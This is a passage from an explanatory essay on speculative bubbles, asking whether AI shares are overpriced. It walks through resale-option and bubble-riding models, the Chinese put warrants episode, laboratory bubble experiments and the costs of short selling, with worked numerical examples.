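The price follows the higher valuation because the more optimistic investor buys the share and the less optimistic one cannot sell short. If Eli could borrow shares after good news, he would sell them at any price above $75, and Dana would no longer set the price alone.

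Today Dana and Eli both value the share at $50, which is the average of Dana's $90 and $10 and of Eli's $75 and $25. If they had to keep the share until it paid out, neither would pay more than that. But next year the owner can sell it for the higher of their two valuations, which will be either $90 or $25, and the average of those is $57.50. Both are therefore willing to pay $57.50 today, which is $7.50 more than they think the share is worth.

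The extra $7.50 is the value of the right to resell, which economists call the resale option. After bad news, Dana expects to get $25 from Eli for a share she thinks is worth $10. After good news, Eli expects to get $90 from Dana for a share he thinks is worth $75. Each expects the other to be the greater fool, and each would be acting sensibly given their own beliefs. Trading gains them nothing as a pair, because the share's payment is the same whoever owns it. If they start with half a share each and a trade costs $4 a share, both would expect their combined wealth to fall by $2.

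Small disagreements can produce a large bubble, because whoever buys a share can later resell it to someone more optimistic. Suppose two investors' valuations always differ by $2, and at each trading date either is equally likely to be the more optimistic. The chance to resell at the next date is worth half of $2, or $1. The buyer at that date will pay another $1 for the chance to resell at the following date, and so on. With twenty trading dates ahead, the price includes $20 for resale, ten times the difference between their valuations. *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) develops a full model of this kind, in which overconfidence makes investors disagree about an asset's value, and they keep trading as their relative optimism changes.

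The model predicts that large bubbles come with heavy trading and volatile prices, because when opinions swing more, the resale option is worth more and investors trade more. The size of a bubble also depends on how many shares are on the market. After a company lists, its insiders usually have to wait some months before they can sell, so few shares trade at first. In the model in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2005), the bubble shrinks when that period ends, because each optimist can carry only so much risk and it takes more optimism to absorb the extra shares.

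Disagreement of this kind could help explain the Bank of America survey, in which managers were split over whether AI shares were in a bubble. A manager who thought they were would still have had a reason to buy if she expected that, after the next good results, some of the others would pay more than she thought the shares were worth.

But Pastor and Veronesi defend high prices by arguing that uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable, which would also make the most volatile shares expensive. Market data on ordinary shares therefore do little to show whether high prices come from this uncertainty or from buying in order to resell. A clearer test needs an asset whose value nobody can reasonably dispute.

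### Worthless warrants in China

China's securities regulator began to introduce warrants in August 2005. A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share to the company that issued it, at a fixed strike price, on or shortly before a set date. If the share trades above the strike price on that date, the warrant is worthless, because its owner can get more by selling in the market. Between June 2005 and October 2007 the main Shanghai share index rose from 1,080 to 6,124. Most of the put warrants were then almost certain to expire worthless, and anyone could see this by looking up the share price.

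Xiong and Yu (2009), in *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, studied all 16 put warrants that expired before May 2008. For each warrant, they found the days when the standard option-pricing formula put its value below 0.0005 yuan, half the smallest price step. Each warrant had between 6 and 165 such days, and the average was 54. On those days the warrants sold for an average of 1 yuan, and each typically changed hands nearly three times a day. Trading averaged 1.26 billion yuan a day per warrant, and on one extreme day investors traded 45.68 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) of a single warrant.

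The clearest case is a put warrant issued by WuLiangYe, a liquor maker, with a strike price a little under 8 yuan. The company's shares rose from 7.11 yuan when it issued the warrant in April 2006 to 71.56 yuan in October 2007. By late July 2007 the warrant was worth zero under the formula, yet it sold for several yuan for most of its remaining eight months of trading.

The formula might be wrong, since it assumes conditions that did not hold in China, so Xiong and Yu worked out a limit that did not depend on it. Chinese rules stopped a share from falling by more than 10% in a day. On 7 March 2008, with 18 trading days left until the warrant expired, WuLiangYe shares closed at 50.61 yuan. Even if they fell by the maximum every day, they would end at 50.61 × 0.9¹⁸, or 7.596 yuan. With a strike price of 7.89 yuan, the warrant could pay at most 0.294 yuan, but it closed that day at 0.543. Thirteen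 of the 16 warrants exceeded their limits at some point. In June 2007 the WuLiangYe warrant closed at 8.15 yuan, above its strike price, which was the most it could have paid even if the shares had become worthless.

The setting rules out several other explanations. A rational bubble of the kind Blanchard and Watson described requires an asset with no end date, and the warrants had one. Bubbles based on private information require some traders to know things about the asset's value that others don't, but the warrants' value followed from a public share price. If buyers had wanted insurance against a fall in the shares, warrant prices should have moved in the opposite direction to share prices, but the two were almost unrelated. If they had wanted lottery tickets, the warrants should occasionally have produced very large gains, but the big moves were more often losses.

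The option to resell explains the warrants' prices better. Chinese law banned investors from selling shares or warrants short. Investors could resell warrants on the day they bought them and paid no stamp tax on them, whereas they had to hold shares overnight. As the last trading day approached and chances to resell ran out, prices fell gradually from about 1.4 yuan with fifty days left to 0.7 yuan with six days left, and then to almost nothing. For a given number of days left, warrants cost more when trading was heavier and prices were more volatile, and less when more of them were in circulation.

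The pattern held even on the last day of trading. In April 2007 the WanHua warrant, which was certain to pay nothing, opened its final session at 0.342 yuan and closed at 0.087. In the last half hour its price doubled from 0.07 to nearly 0.15, fell back, and reached 0.14 again with twelve minutes to go. Anyone who bought at 0.07 and sold at 0.14 doubled their money.

Some buyers were confused. Of the 13 warrants that had no chance of paying out, nine were exercised anyway by some of their owners, who therefore sold shares to the company for less than the market price. At the final minute, unfilled orders to buy these warrants still averaged 1.1 million yuan. Other buyers knew what they were doing. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, the most active 1% of accounts did half of the warrant trading there and made a profit. This market therefore had the two groups that a greater-fool trade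 needs, people who could see the mispricing and people who could not.

Xiong and Yu had no records of individual traders, so they inferred the motive for buying from prices. VoxChina's *Feedback Trading and the Chinese Put Warrants Bubble*, the researchers' own summary of a later study, draws on the records of a large Chinese securities firm. It reports that people's trading depended on the returns they had already earned from warrants. Many buyers may therefore have expected to resell at a profit because they had done so before, without any view about who would buy next.

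Wang, Zhou and Zhu (2021), in *The Chinese warrant bubble*, dispute that most of the prices were irrational. Investors who thought Chinese shares were too expensive could not sell them short, and a put warrant was one of the few ways to bet on a fall. They find that a pricing model that includes those restrictions can explain warrant prices except around the expiry dates. The restrictions may well explain part of the price early in a warrant's life, but they cannot explain a price above the warrant's strike price, or above the most it could pay given the daily limit on price falls.

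The warrants show that buyers' hopes of reselling can alone sustain a price, but not how much of an AI share's price depends on such hopes. Large American companies earn profits, and investors can sell their shares short. The warrants were also small, new, unfamiliar and easier to trade than shares, all of which favoured speculation.

### Markets where everyone knows the value

In laboratory markets, researchers can fix an asset's value and tell every trader what it is. *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) describes the best-known design. Participants traded an asset for 15 or 30 periods. At the end of each period, every unit paid the same dividend, drawn at random from a list of amounts that all participants knew.

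If the average dividend is 24 cents and 15 dividends remain, a unit of such an asset is worth $3.60. Its value falls by 24 cents after each dividend, reaching zero after the last. A price that stays flat or rises therefore moves away from fundamental value. In 14 of 22 experiments, prices rose well above fundamental value and then crashed.

Smith and colleagues also found a simple rule for how prices moved. The change in the average price from one period to the next was roughly

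−(average dividend) + β × (bids − offers in the previous period),

where β is a positive number. When bids and offers balanced, the price fell by one dividend, just as the value did. When would-be buyers outnumbered sellers, the price rose, and Smith and colleagues read that surplus of bids as a sign that traders hoped to gain from price rises. Because everybody had the same information about dividends, they concluded that what traders lacked was a shared expectation of how the others would behave. Traders acquired one by seeing a boom end.

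Other researchers have often used the design. They have found bubbles under other trading rules, with assets that resemble lottery tickets, and with assets whose value stays constant. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers.

But high prices in such a market do not prove that people are speculating, because some participants may not understand the asset. In 2001 Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott tested this by banning resale. Buyers could then only keep the asset and collect dividends, so they had no reason to pay more than the dividends could be worth. In one version of the experiment, 6 of 36 participants still made at least one trade that was bound to leave them worse off. Some laboratory trades that look like greater-fool trades are therefore mistakes.

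### The bubble game

Moinas and Pouget (2013), in *The Bubble Game*, designed an experiment that can distinguish the two. The experimenters announce to everyone that an asset pays nothing, and three traders in turn can buy it. Each trader's price is ten times the previous trader's. A buyer puts up 1 euro of her own, and an outside financier, played by the experimenters, supplies the rest. She gets 10 euros if the next trader also buys, and loses her euro if she cannot resell. A trader who declines keeps her euro.

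Traders do not know whether they are first, second or third, but they can infer something about their position from the price. The experimenters draw the first price at random. It is 1 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. A trader who sees a price of 1 must be first, and a trader who sees 10 cannot be last. At any price of 100 or more, the probabilities of being first, second and third are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

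No trader can therefore be sure of being last. If a trader at a high price expects the others to buy, she has a three in seven chance of winning 10 euros. That is worth about 4.29 euros on average, compared with the 1 euro she would keep by declining. Buying is then reasonable, even though everyone knows that the asset is worthless and that one of the three traders will lose. The bubble can exist here because prices have no ceiling. With a ceiling, a trader offered the highest price would know she was last and refuse to buy, and rational traders before her would foresee this and refuse too.

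In other versions of the game, the experimenters capped the first price at 1, 100 or 10,000, to represent the limit on the money in an economy. A trader who sees the highest possible price knows that she is last and should decline to buy. By backward induction, the traders before her should decline too. Buying at the highest price is therefore a mistake, but traders who buy at lower prices may be betting on other people's mistakes.

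In the experiment, 234 business students in Toulouse each played once. Of the 29 who saw the highest possible price, 3 bought, which Moinas and Pouget treat as the baseline rate of error. Among students who saw a price of 1 or 10, 77% bought when there was a price ceiling, and all bought when there was none. Without a ceiling, 54% bought at prices where they might have been last. Students generally bought more readily when they were less likely to be last and when it took more steps of reasoning to see that the bubble had to collapse.

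A few people who misunderstand an asset can give others who understand it good reasons to buy. In the version of the game with the lowest ceiling, the second trader knows that she is second. If 3 in 29 last traders buy by mistake, her purchase brings in about 1.03 euros on average, so buying is a roughly fair bet even if she understands the game perfectly. The first trader has a better bet, knowing that some second traders will buy.

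Moinas and Pouget fitted several models of imperfect reasoning to players' choices. The familiar model of speculation, in which each player believes that the others think less deeply, fitted worse than one in which players sometimes choose badly, mostly when a mistake loses them little, and allow for the same in others. Another model that fitted well has players group similar situations together and expect average behaviour in all of them. A trader who reasons like that sees that most people buy, but overlooks that the next trader may know the bubble is about to end.

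A student risked only 1 euro, even at a price of 10,000, and Moinas and Pouget note that this may have made buying more tempting. They also point out that most real traders invest other people's money and have limited liability, so in this respect a fund manager is more like a student in the game than like someone investing their own savings.

### Whether experience ends the trade

Beginners' mistakes don't seem to fully explain overpricing, since it can persist as traders gain experience. Smith and colleagues found that experience made bubbles less likely but did not eliminate them. In a 2005 experiment by Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore, bubbles tended to disappear even when only some of the traders were experienced. But Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018) reached the conclusion in their title, *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*. In Moinas and Pouget's bubble game, students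 who played five times against changing opponents still speculated, as did executives on a business course who played once.

The designs may explain some of the difference. In a market with known dividends, a trader who has lived through one crash has learned that the others will sell before the end, and can sell sooner next time. In the bubble game without a ceiling, a crash teaches no such lesson, because buying was a sensible bet all along. Experience can correct a mistake about what an asset is worth, but it may only make a speculator better at reselling.

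Laboratory markets also usually keep the same people from start to finish, whereas a boom draws in new ones. Xiong and Yu think this inflow of inexperienced investors helped the warrant bubble last, and that experiments with a fixed group often miss this effect. Newcomers also bring money, and Razen, Huber and Kirchler (2016) tested its effect in 36 laboratory markets in *Cash Inflow and Trading Horizon in Asset Markets*. They found bubbles and crashes in the markets where cash kept coming in and trading went on for a long time.

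## Waiting for others to sell first

Shareholders choose when to sell, whereas traders in Moinas and Pouget's bubble game get one chance to buy, in an order set by the experimenters. Shareholders do well only if they sell before most of the others. Abreu and Brunnermeier built the standard model of that choice in 2003. It concerns arbitrageurs, well-informed professionals who trade to profit from wrong prices. In the model, they all come to know that shares are overpriced, and together they own enough to end the bubble in a day, yet they may hold on for a year or more. Economists call this riding a bubble, which means knowingly holding an overpriced asset and planning to sell before the price falls.

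### A boom that outlasts its reasons

The model starts with good news, such as a new technology. The share price begins to rise at a rate g, which is higher than the safe interest rate r, and for a while the companies' prospects really do improve that fast. At some date, t0, the good news runs out. From then on fundamental value grows only at r, but the price keeps rising at g because a group of enthusiastic investors believe that the boom will never end. If β is the bubble's share of the price, then t years after t0

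β = 1 − e^(−(g − r) × t).

If the price grows at g = 25% a year and fundamental value at r = 5%, both continuously compounded, the bubble makes up 18% of the price after one year, 33% after two and 45% after three.

Nobody directly observes t0, the time when value began to fall behind price. Arbitrageurs notice the gap one after another over η years. One who notices today knows that t0 fell within the last η years, but not whether she is among the first or the last to notice.

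The bubble bursts once a fraction κ of the arbitrageurs have sold, because the enthusiasts only have enough money to buy that many arbitrageurs' shares. The price does not react before then, and then it immediately drops to fundamental value. If too few arbitrageurs sell, the bubble bursts anyway when it reaches a maximum share of the price, β̄.

| Symbol | Meaning | First example |
|---|---|---|
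| g | Yearly growth of the price during the boom | 25% |
| r | Safe interest rate | 5% |
| λ | Chance per year that the good news runs out, if it has not yet | 5% |
| η | Years until every arbitrageur has noticed | 6 |
| κ | Fraction of arbitrageurs who must sell to burst the bubble | 50% |
| β̄ | Largest share of the price that the bubble can reach | 70% |

The arbitrageurs know these numbers, so t0 is the only parameter they are unsure about. None has enough capital to burst the bubble alone, and none knows when enough others will sell. Abreu and Brunnermeier call this the synchronisation problem. The arbitrageurs have to act together to end the bubble, but they are also rivals, because only the first κ of them can sell at the high price. Levin points out that they gain from their failure to coordinate, at the enthusiasts' expense.

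### When to sell

Suppose an arbitrageur named Fay owns $100 of shares that she thinks are worth $50. Their price is rising at a rate 20 percentage points a year above the return on cash. If she waits another month and the bubble survives, she earns about $1.67 more than she would have on cash. If it bursts, she loses $50. Waiting pays on average as long as the chance of a burst that month is below $1.67 ÷ $50, or 3.3%, which corresponds to a hazard rate of 40% a year.

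The general rule compares the same two amounts over a very short time. Waiting earns (g − r) times the price, and it risks losing β times the price with a probability given by the hazard rate, h. So an arbitrageur should hold while

h < (g − r) ÷ β

and sell once h rises above that level. The highest hazard rate worth accepting depends on how fast the price is rising and how large the bubble is:

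| Bubble's share of the price | Price beats cash by 10 points a year | By 20 points | By 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 80% | 120% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 75% | 13% | 27% | 40% |

These are high rates. A bubble with a constant hazard rate of 40% a year would last two and a half years on average and have about a one-in-three chance of bursting within twelve months. At 120%, it would last ten months on average.

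A fund manager who told Bank of America that AI shares were in a bubble but kept them could have been following this rule. If she thought 40% of the price was bubble and expected the shares to beat cash by 15 percentage points a year while the boom lasted, she should have sold only if she thought the hazard rate was above 37.5% a year. We can't judge her decision without knowing both how overpriced she thought the shares were and when she expected them to fall.

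In Blanchard and Watson's model, holding the bubble is only a fair bet. In this model, enthusiasts set how fast the price grows, so holding the bubble is better than a fair bet whenever the risk of an imminent crash (the hazard rate) is low.

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, arbitrageurs do not mind risk and pay a fixed cost to trade, so they hold as much as they can until the rule requires them to sell, and then sell everything. Arbitrageurs who disliked risk would sell gradually, but Abreu and Brunnermeier say that including this would complicate the model without adding much insight.

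### How long the bubble lasts

Applying the rule requires a hazard rate, which depends on what the other arbitrageurs do. In the first example, half of them must sell to burst the bubble. It takes six years for all of them to notice the bubble, so half have noticed after three years and could end it then. If each waits τ years after noticing before selling, the bubble bursts 3 + τ years after t0. The model's solution is a τ that no arbitrageur would want to change if the others kept to it.

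When Fay's time to sell arrives, the bubble is still alive. So t0 cannot be more than three years before the day she noticed, or half of the others would already have sold. It lies somewhere in a three-year window, and the bubble is about to burst if it lies at the very start. If all dates in the window were equally likely, the hazard rate would be one in three per year. Earlier dates are a little more likely, because each year there is a 5% chance that the good news runs out, and this raises the rate to

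h = λ ÷ (1 − e^(−λ × 3)) = 0.05 ÷ 0.139 = 35.9%.

By the sell-out rule, Fay should sell when (g − r) ÷ β equals 35.9%. Since g − r is 0.20, this happens when β, the bubble's share of the price, is 0.20 ÷ 0.359, or 56%. A bubble takes 4.07 years to reach that share. It takes three years for half of the arbitrageurs to notice the bubble, so each arbitrageur waits the remaining 1.07 years after noticing before selling.

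Before that point, Fay's hazard rate is lower. Every day that the bubble survives rules out the earliest remaining date for t0, so her window shrinks and her risk grows:

| Time since Fay noticed | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 6 months | 31% |
| 12 months | 35% |
| 13 months | 36%, so she sells |
| 18 months, if she stayed | 41% |

A share that cost $100 at t0 sells for $277 when the bubble bursts but is worth only $123, so the price falls by 56%. By then, half of the arbitrageurs have sold, 18% know about the bubble but are still waiting to sell, and 32% have not noticed it.

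Riding the bubble in this example is a risky way to make an average gain of about 3% compared with selling at once and holding cash. On the day she notices, Fay has a 72% chance of selling in time, which would leave her 24% better off, and a 28% chance of waiting too long, which would leave her about 51% worse off.

In the second example, the enthusiasts can buy the shares of 90% of the arbitrageurs. All the arbitrageurs notice the bubble within three years, and it can grow to at most half of the price, which takes 3.47 years. The other numbers stay the same. If an arbitrageur expects the bubble to last until it reaches that limit, she should sell when her hazard rate reaches 0.20 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, about nine and a half months after she notices. When the bubble reaches its limit, 89% of the arbitrageurs have sold, just short of the 90% needed to burst it. The bubble therefore lasts the full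 3.47 years, and for the last five or six months every arbitrageur knows that shares are overpriced.

The bubble's duration depends little on 89% being so close to 90%. If the enthusiasts could absorb only 88%, the arbitrageurs' selling would burst it after 3.41 years instead of 3.47.

How long a bubble lasts depends heavily on how long it takes everyone to notice. Changing only η in the first example gives:

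| Years until everyone has noticed | Each arbitrageur waits | Bubble bursts after | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 month | 1.1 years | 20% |
| 4 | 5 months | 2.4 years | 38% |
| 6 | 13 months | 4.1 years | 56% |
| 8 | 26 months | 6.0 years, at its limit | 70% |

When arbitrageurs notice the overpricing at very different times, each has less reason to fear that the others are about to sell. A higher κ has the same effect, because more of them must sell before the bubble bursts. Arbitrageurs wait only if λ, the yearly chance of the good news running out, is lower than g − r. If λ were 20% instead of 5%, those in the first example would sell as soon as they noticed the overpricing.

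These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured η or κ for AI shares. The table shows how much the answer changes when η changes by two years.

### Why working backwards does not end the bubble

All the arbitrageurs know that the bubble must burst by the time it reaches its maximum size. If they also all knew t0, the time when the bubble began, backward induction would rule the bubble out, because each would try to sell just before the others and it would never grow.

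When they don't know t0, the same reasoning starts but soon runs out of force. In the first example, if nobody ever sold, the bubble would burst after 6.0 years with a 70% fall. An arbitrageur who expected that would sell 2.2 years after noticing. If they all did so, the bubble would burst after 5.2 years, so each would want to sell sooner:

| If each sells this long after noticing | The bubble bursts after | Fall in price |
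|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.0 years | 70% |
| 2.2 years | 5.2 years | 64% |
| 1.7 years | 4.7 years | 61% |
| 1.4 years | 4.4 years | 58% |
| 1.2 years | 4.2 years | 57% |
| 1.07 years | 4.07 years | 56% |

The steps get smaller and stop at 1.07 years because a bubble that bursts earlier is smaller, so an arbitrageur who stays too long loses less and has less reason to hurry. In the second example, there is no first step. An arbitrageur who expects the bubble to last until its limit does best to sell nine and a half months after noticing it, and if all arbitrageurs do this, too few sell in time to burst the bubble earlier.

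Backward induction works only if investors agree on a last date. Here they all agree that a last date exists, but each estimates a different range for it because each noticed the overpricing at a different time. Waiting does not bring their estimates together, because the overpricing never becomes common knowledge on its own.

Abreu and Brunnermeier also prove that, technical conditions aside, this is the only possible outcome under their assumptions. Many similar models allow either a bubble or no bubble without determining which will occur, but in this one the arbitrageurs always wait.

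### Why small news can cause a large fall

A shared signal might help arbitrageurs sell at the same time, but a date that everyone can foresee does not work. Abreu and Brunnermeier give the example of Friday, 13 April 2001. If everyone planned to sell that day, each would prefer to sell the day before, so the plan would fail.

Unexpected news is different, because nobody can sell ahead of it. Suppose that, in the first example, arbitrageurs who have known about the bubble for at least six months watch for such news and expect one another to sell when it comes. If news arrives 3.6 years after t0, those who noticed the bubble in the first 3.1 years sell. They are 52% of all arbitrageurs, which is enough to burst the bubble, and the price falls by half even if the news was not about the companies.

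If the same news had arrived after 3.3 years, only 47% would have sold, and the bubble would have survived. Investors would then learn that t0 was more recent than they had feared. For a while they would have no reason to fear a burst, so even those who had sold before the news would buy back in. Abreu and Brunnermeier conclude that a failed attack temporarily strengthens a bubble.

A drop in the price can itself be the signal to sell. In his lecture slides, Brunnermeier suggests a fall of more than 5%, or a break through a level traders watch. Anyone who sells after a drop loses money if the market recovers, because they have to buy back at the old, higher price. Only arbitrageurs who have known about the bubble for a long time will take that risk. If enough of them sell, the drop turns into a crash. Otherwise the price rebounds, and a second drop soon afterwards is less likely to frighten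 investors. If AI shares were already in a bubble during the tariff scare of early 2025, the recovery would have made arbitrageurs more willing to hold. Because prices can rebound during a bubble, a rebound is weak evidence that they are justified.

The model does not predict which news will matter. In one possible outcome, everybody ignores all of it because each expects the others to. Investors may also react to one kind of news for a few years and then switch to another. Abreu and Brunnermeier recall that American trade figures drove the market in the 1980s, but that by the late 1990s investors ignored them and reacted to the remarks of Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve.

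### Where the buyers come from

The professional arbitrageurs in this model profit from enthusiasts who will buy any share they are offered, up to a limit, and who never change their minds while the boom lasts. Abreu and Brunnermeier take these enthusiasts from earlier research on overconfidence and trend-chasing without explaining their behaviour, and ask only whether professionals would correct the resulting price. The model is therefore good evidence that professionals will not necessarily stop a bubble, but it does not show how one begins.

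Doblas-Madrid (2012), in *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, removed the enthusiasts, so all the investors in his model are rational. The price rises because their incomes grow and they put the money into the asset. They buy for much the same reason as in Conlon's model, except that the "good sellers" are now investors who urgently need cash. *Why Bubbles Occur* concludes that bubbles of this kind need people with different beliefs, but that all of them can be rational.

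Both versions assume, without explaining, that ever more money arrives, from new enthusiasts in the 2003 model and from growing incomes in the 2012 model. In *Credit-Fuelled Bubbles* (Doblas-Madrid and Lansing, 2016), the money comes instead from loans secured on the asset. A higher price lets buyers borrow more, and their purchases raise the price further, so in this model looser lending makes bubbles grow faster and last longer.

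### The price that hides selling

A more serious weakness is the assumption that sales do not affect the price until a fraction κ of the arbitrageurs have sold. In the second example, 89% of the arbitrageurs leave the market without moving the price. Abreu and Brunnermeier admit that if the price responded to each sale, and nothing else affected it, arbitrageurs could work out t0 from the price and would stop waiting. They thought random noise in prices would hide the sales and preserve their main results, but they did not show this.

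*Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) shows that the waiting time depends on whether players can see one another sell. It studies a version of the 2003 model with a limited number of players. If players cannot see one another's sales, and there are very many players, the waiting time is the same as in the 2003 model. If they can see every sale, everyone sells as soon as the first player does, and the waiting time shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. With thousands of investors, somebody is almost certain to sell in the next instant, so waiting is too risky.

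Doblas-Madrid answers this by adding the noise that Abreu and Brunnermeier left out. Random changes in how many people need cash make it hard to tell whether a price is weak because informed investors have started to sell. The noisier the market, the better an investor's chance of selling before the others notice.

*Finite Bubbles, Infinite Bubbles, and Crypto Assets* (Araujo and Doblas-Madrid, 2026) presents a simpler model without that noise, in which all investors are rational and selling is easy to spot. Investors fall into many small groups, which learn at different times that the asset is overpriced. The price in each period is the money coming in divided by the number of shares on sale. If 10% of investors sell in every period because they need cash, and a group of just 0.5% also decides to sell, the price is about 5% lower than expected and everyone can tell that a group has sold.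 The group can sell only because all orders go in before anyone sees the price.

Only one group can therefore sell at the top. In the last period before its planned exit, a group faces a slightly worse than even chance that another group will sell first. If a crash would wipe out almost all of the asset's value, staying in is worthwhile only if the price at least doubles relative to cash when the bubble survives. When there are many groups and all of them know about the bubble, the price must come close to doubling every period. This can happen in a model, but it poorly describes a boom in the shares of large companies. Without noise to hide the sellers, bubbles among fully rational investors appear to need extreme price growth.

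*Rational Expectations Fools' Bubbles* drops the rule that investors must place orders before they see the price. They trade in an ordinary market but are uncertain about several things at once, so they can't work out who knows what. This answers the complaint that the result depends on artificial trading rules, but it doesn't show whether real prices are noisy enough to hide the selling.

Araujo and Doblas-Madrid also question the 2003 assumption that every bubble has the same maximum lifespan, whenever it starts. They derive that lifespan from the asset's single payment, which arrives at an unknown date and is larger the later it arrives. The assumption holds only if the payment grows with delay at exactly the same rate as buyers' incomes, which would be a coincidence.

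If the payment grows faster than incomes, a long enough wait justifies any price buyers can afford, and only technologies that pay off early can have a bubble. In Araujo and Doblas-Madrid's example, the earliest payoff is in period 100, and no bubble can form if the payoff comes in period 200 or later. Investors whose information points to period 100 can ride the bubble for 100 periods, while those whose information points to period 199 can ride it for just one. If the payment grows more slowly than incomes, no payoff date justifies the price. A bubble can then survive even when its existence is common knowledge, if the price rises fast enough to compensate for the risk of a total loss. Araujo and Doblas-Madrid apply this case to cryptocurrencies that pay their owners nothing.

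People who expect AI to transform the economy slowly but enormously are in effect assuming that the payment grows faster than incomes. If it does, evidence of delay does not prove that AI shares are overpriced.

### Clock games in the laboratory

Brunnermeier and Morgan also tested the theory on 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2003. Students played in groups of six, each with one asset to sell. Its price started at 1 unit of experimental money and rose by 2% in every period of about half a second. In each period there was a 1% chance that the asset's true value would stop growing. Some time after it stopped, each player received a private message that the price was above the true value. The round ended once three players had sold, and the other three got only the true value.

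The experiment had three versions. In the basic version, the message arrived between 1 and 90 periods after the value stopped growing. In the compressed version, the longest delay was 50 periods. In the visible version it was again 90, but players learned whenever somebody sold. Each session had 45 rounds, and the results come from the last 25, when players' behaviour had settled.

| Version | Predicted wait after the message | Observed wait | Predicted life of the bubble | Observed life |
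|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 periods | 7 to 12 | 62 periods | 43 |
| Compressed | 5 periods | 4 to 7 | 26 periods | 26 |
| Visible sales | 14 periods (first seller) | 7 (first seller) | 28 periods | 32 |

Players waited to sell after learning that the asset was overpriced, and they waited longer when the messages were more spread out. The observed waits in the table leave out players who were still holding when the round ended. Accounting for them raises the estimated wait to about 17 periods in the basic version and 11 in the compressed one. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but its predicted waits are off by several periods in both versions.

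When players could see one another's sales, the first sale set off a rush to sell, as the theory predicts. The second sale came about 4 periods after the first, compared with 23 in the basic version, and the third came 2 periods after the second, compared with 15. The theory requires these later sales to be instant, which they were not quite, but the results are strong evidence that bubbles last longer when people cannot see one another sell.

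Owners of AI shares are somewhere between the two situations. They can see some selling in Bank of America's monthly survey and in brokers' figures on hedge-fund trading, but only in total and after a delay.

The theory failed in other ways. In more than a tenth of rounds in the basic and visible versions, three players sold before the asset was overpriced. Players also sold sooner after the message if the price had already been rising for a long time, although in theory only the time since the message should matter. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some players took their gains once the price reached a level they were happy with. If professional investors do the same, a boom would become more fragile the longer it lasted, even if nobody learned anything new.

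*Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* repeated the test with two other groups of participants. They too sold sooner than the theory predicts, though the gap narrowed with practice. They also sold sooner when they watched the price climb and could sell at any moment than when they had to choose a selling time in advance. An investor who decides day by day may therefore leave a bubble earlier than one who sets an exit rule at the start.

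## The cost of betting against a bubble, and of staying out of it

An investor who sells an overpriced share too early misses some of the gain. An investor who bets on a fall can lose everything, even if the price eventually falls. Professionals who avoid the share may lose clients while it rises. Economists use the term "limits of arbitrage" for the costs and risks that stop informed investors from correcting a wrong price.

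### Selling a borrowed share

A short seller borrows a share, usually from a pension fund or index fund through a broker, sells it, and later has to buy a share to return. Suppose Gus borrows and sells a share at $100. His broker keeps the $100 and asks Gus for another $50 as collateral, so his account contains $150. If the price falls to $40, Gus buys a share, returns it and has made $60 before fees.

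But Gus owes a share, whatever it costs. If the price rises to $115, buying one back would leave $35 in the account, about 30% of the share's price. Brokers commonly require at least that much, so above $115 Gus gets a margin call, a demand for more cash immediately. If he can't pay, the broker uses the account to buy a share and ends the trade. If the broker has to buy at $150, the share takes everything in the account and Gus loses his $50. He gains nothing if the price later falls to $40, even though he was right that the share was overpriced.

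He could survive by putting in more money, at the expense of his return:

| Highest price before the fall to $40 | Gus's own money needed | Return from the $60 gain |
|---|---|---|
| $115 | $50 | 120% |
| $150 | $95 | 63% |
| $200 | $160 | 38% |
| $300 | $290 | 21% |

A losing short position also grows. If a fund with $1,000 sells short one $100 share, the bet is 10% of the fund. If the price doubles, the fund has $900 and owes a $200 share, which is 22% of its remaining money. A fund that buys a $100 share and sees the price halve then has only 5% of its money in that share. So a careful manager who is losing on a short often has to buy back some of the shares, which pushes the price up.

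The lender charges a fee, usually well under 1% a year for shares in a large company but sometimes more than 30% for shares that are hard to find. The lender can also recall the share at any time. If the broker cannot borrow another, Gus has to buy one at that day's price. When many short sellers have to buy at once, their purchases drive the price up and force others to buy too, which traders call a short squeeze.

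A put option, like the Chinese put warrants, limits the buyer's loss to what they paid for it. But it expires, so the buyer has to be right about when the price will fall as well as what the asset is worth, and sellers charge more for puts when they expect large price moves.

### When pessimists drop out of the price

An investor who owns no shares can push a price down only by selling short. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller showed that when people cannot do this, the most optimistic investors set the price. Suppose a company has 100 shares and 400 investors, each with room for one share, whose valuations range evenly from $50 to $150. The shares go to the 100 most optimistic investors, who all value them at $125 or more, and the price settles at $125, which is $25 above the average valuation. The price would be the same even if the other 300 investors thought the shares were worthless.

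If the 100 most pessimistic investors each borow a share and sell it, there must be 200 buyers instead of 100, and the 200th will pay only $100. When nobody can sell short, greater disagreement raises the price. If valuations ranged from $0 to $200, the average would still be $100, but the price would be $150.

In Miller's model, no buyer pays more than she thinks the share is worth, so no one is making a greater-fool trade. Any resale option would raise the price further.

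Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia objected in 1987 that sensible buyers know the pessimists are missing from the market and lower their own valuations to allow for it. A ban on short selling would then delay the effect of bad news on the price without raising the price on average. Miller's result therefore holds only if buyers fail to make this allowance. A famous case from March 2000 suggests that some buyers fail to make even simpler allowances.

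### Palm and 3Com

On 2 March 2000 the network-equipment maker 3Com sold the public about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Anyone who wanted Palm shares could therefore buy 3Com shares and wait, and would also keep a stake in 3Com's other businesses.

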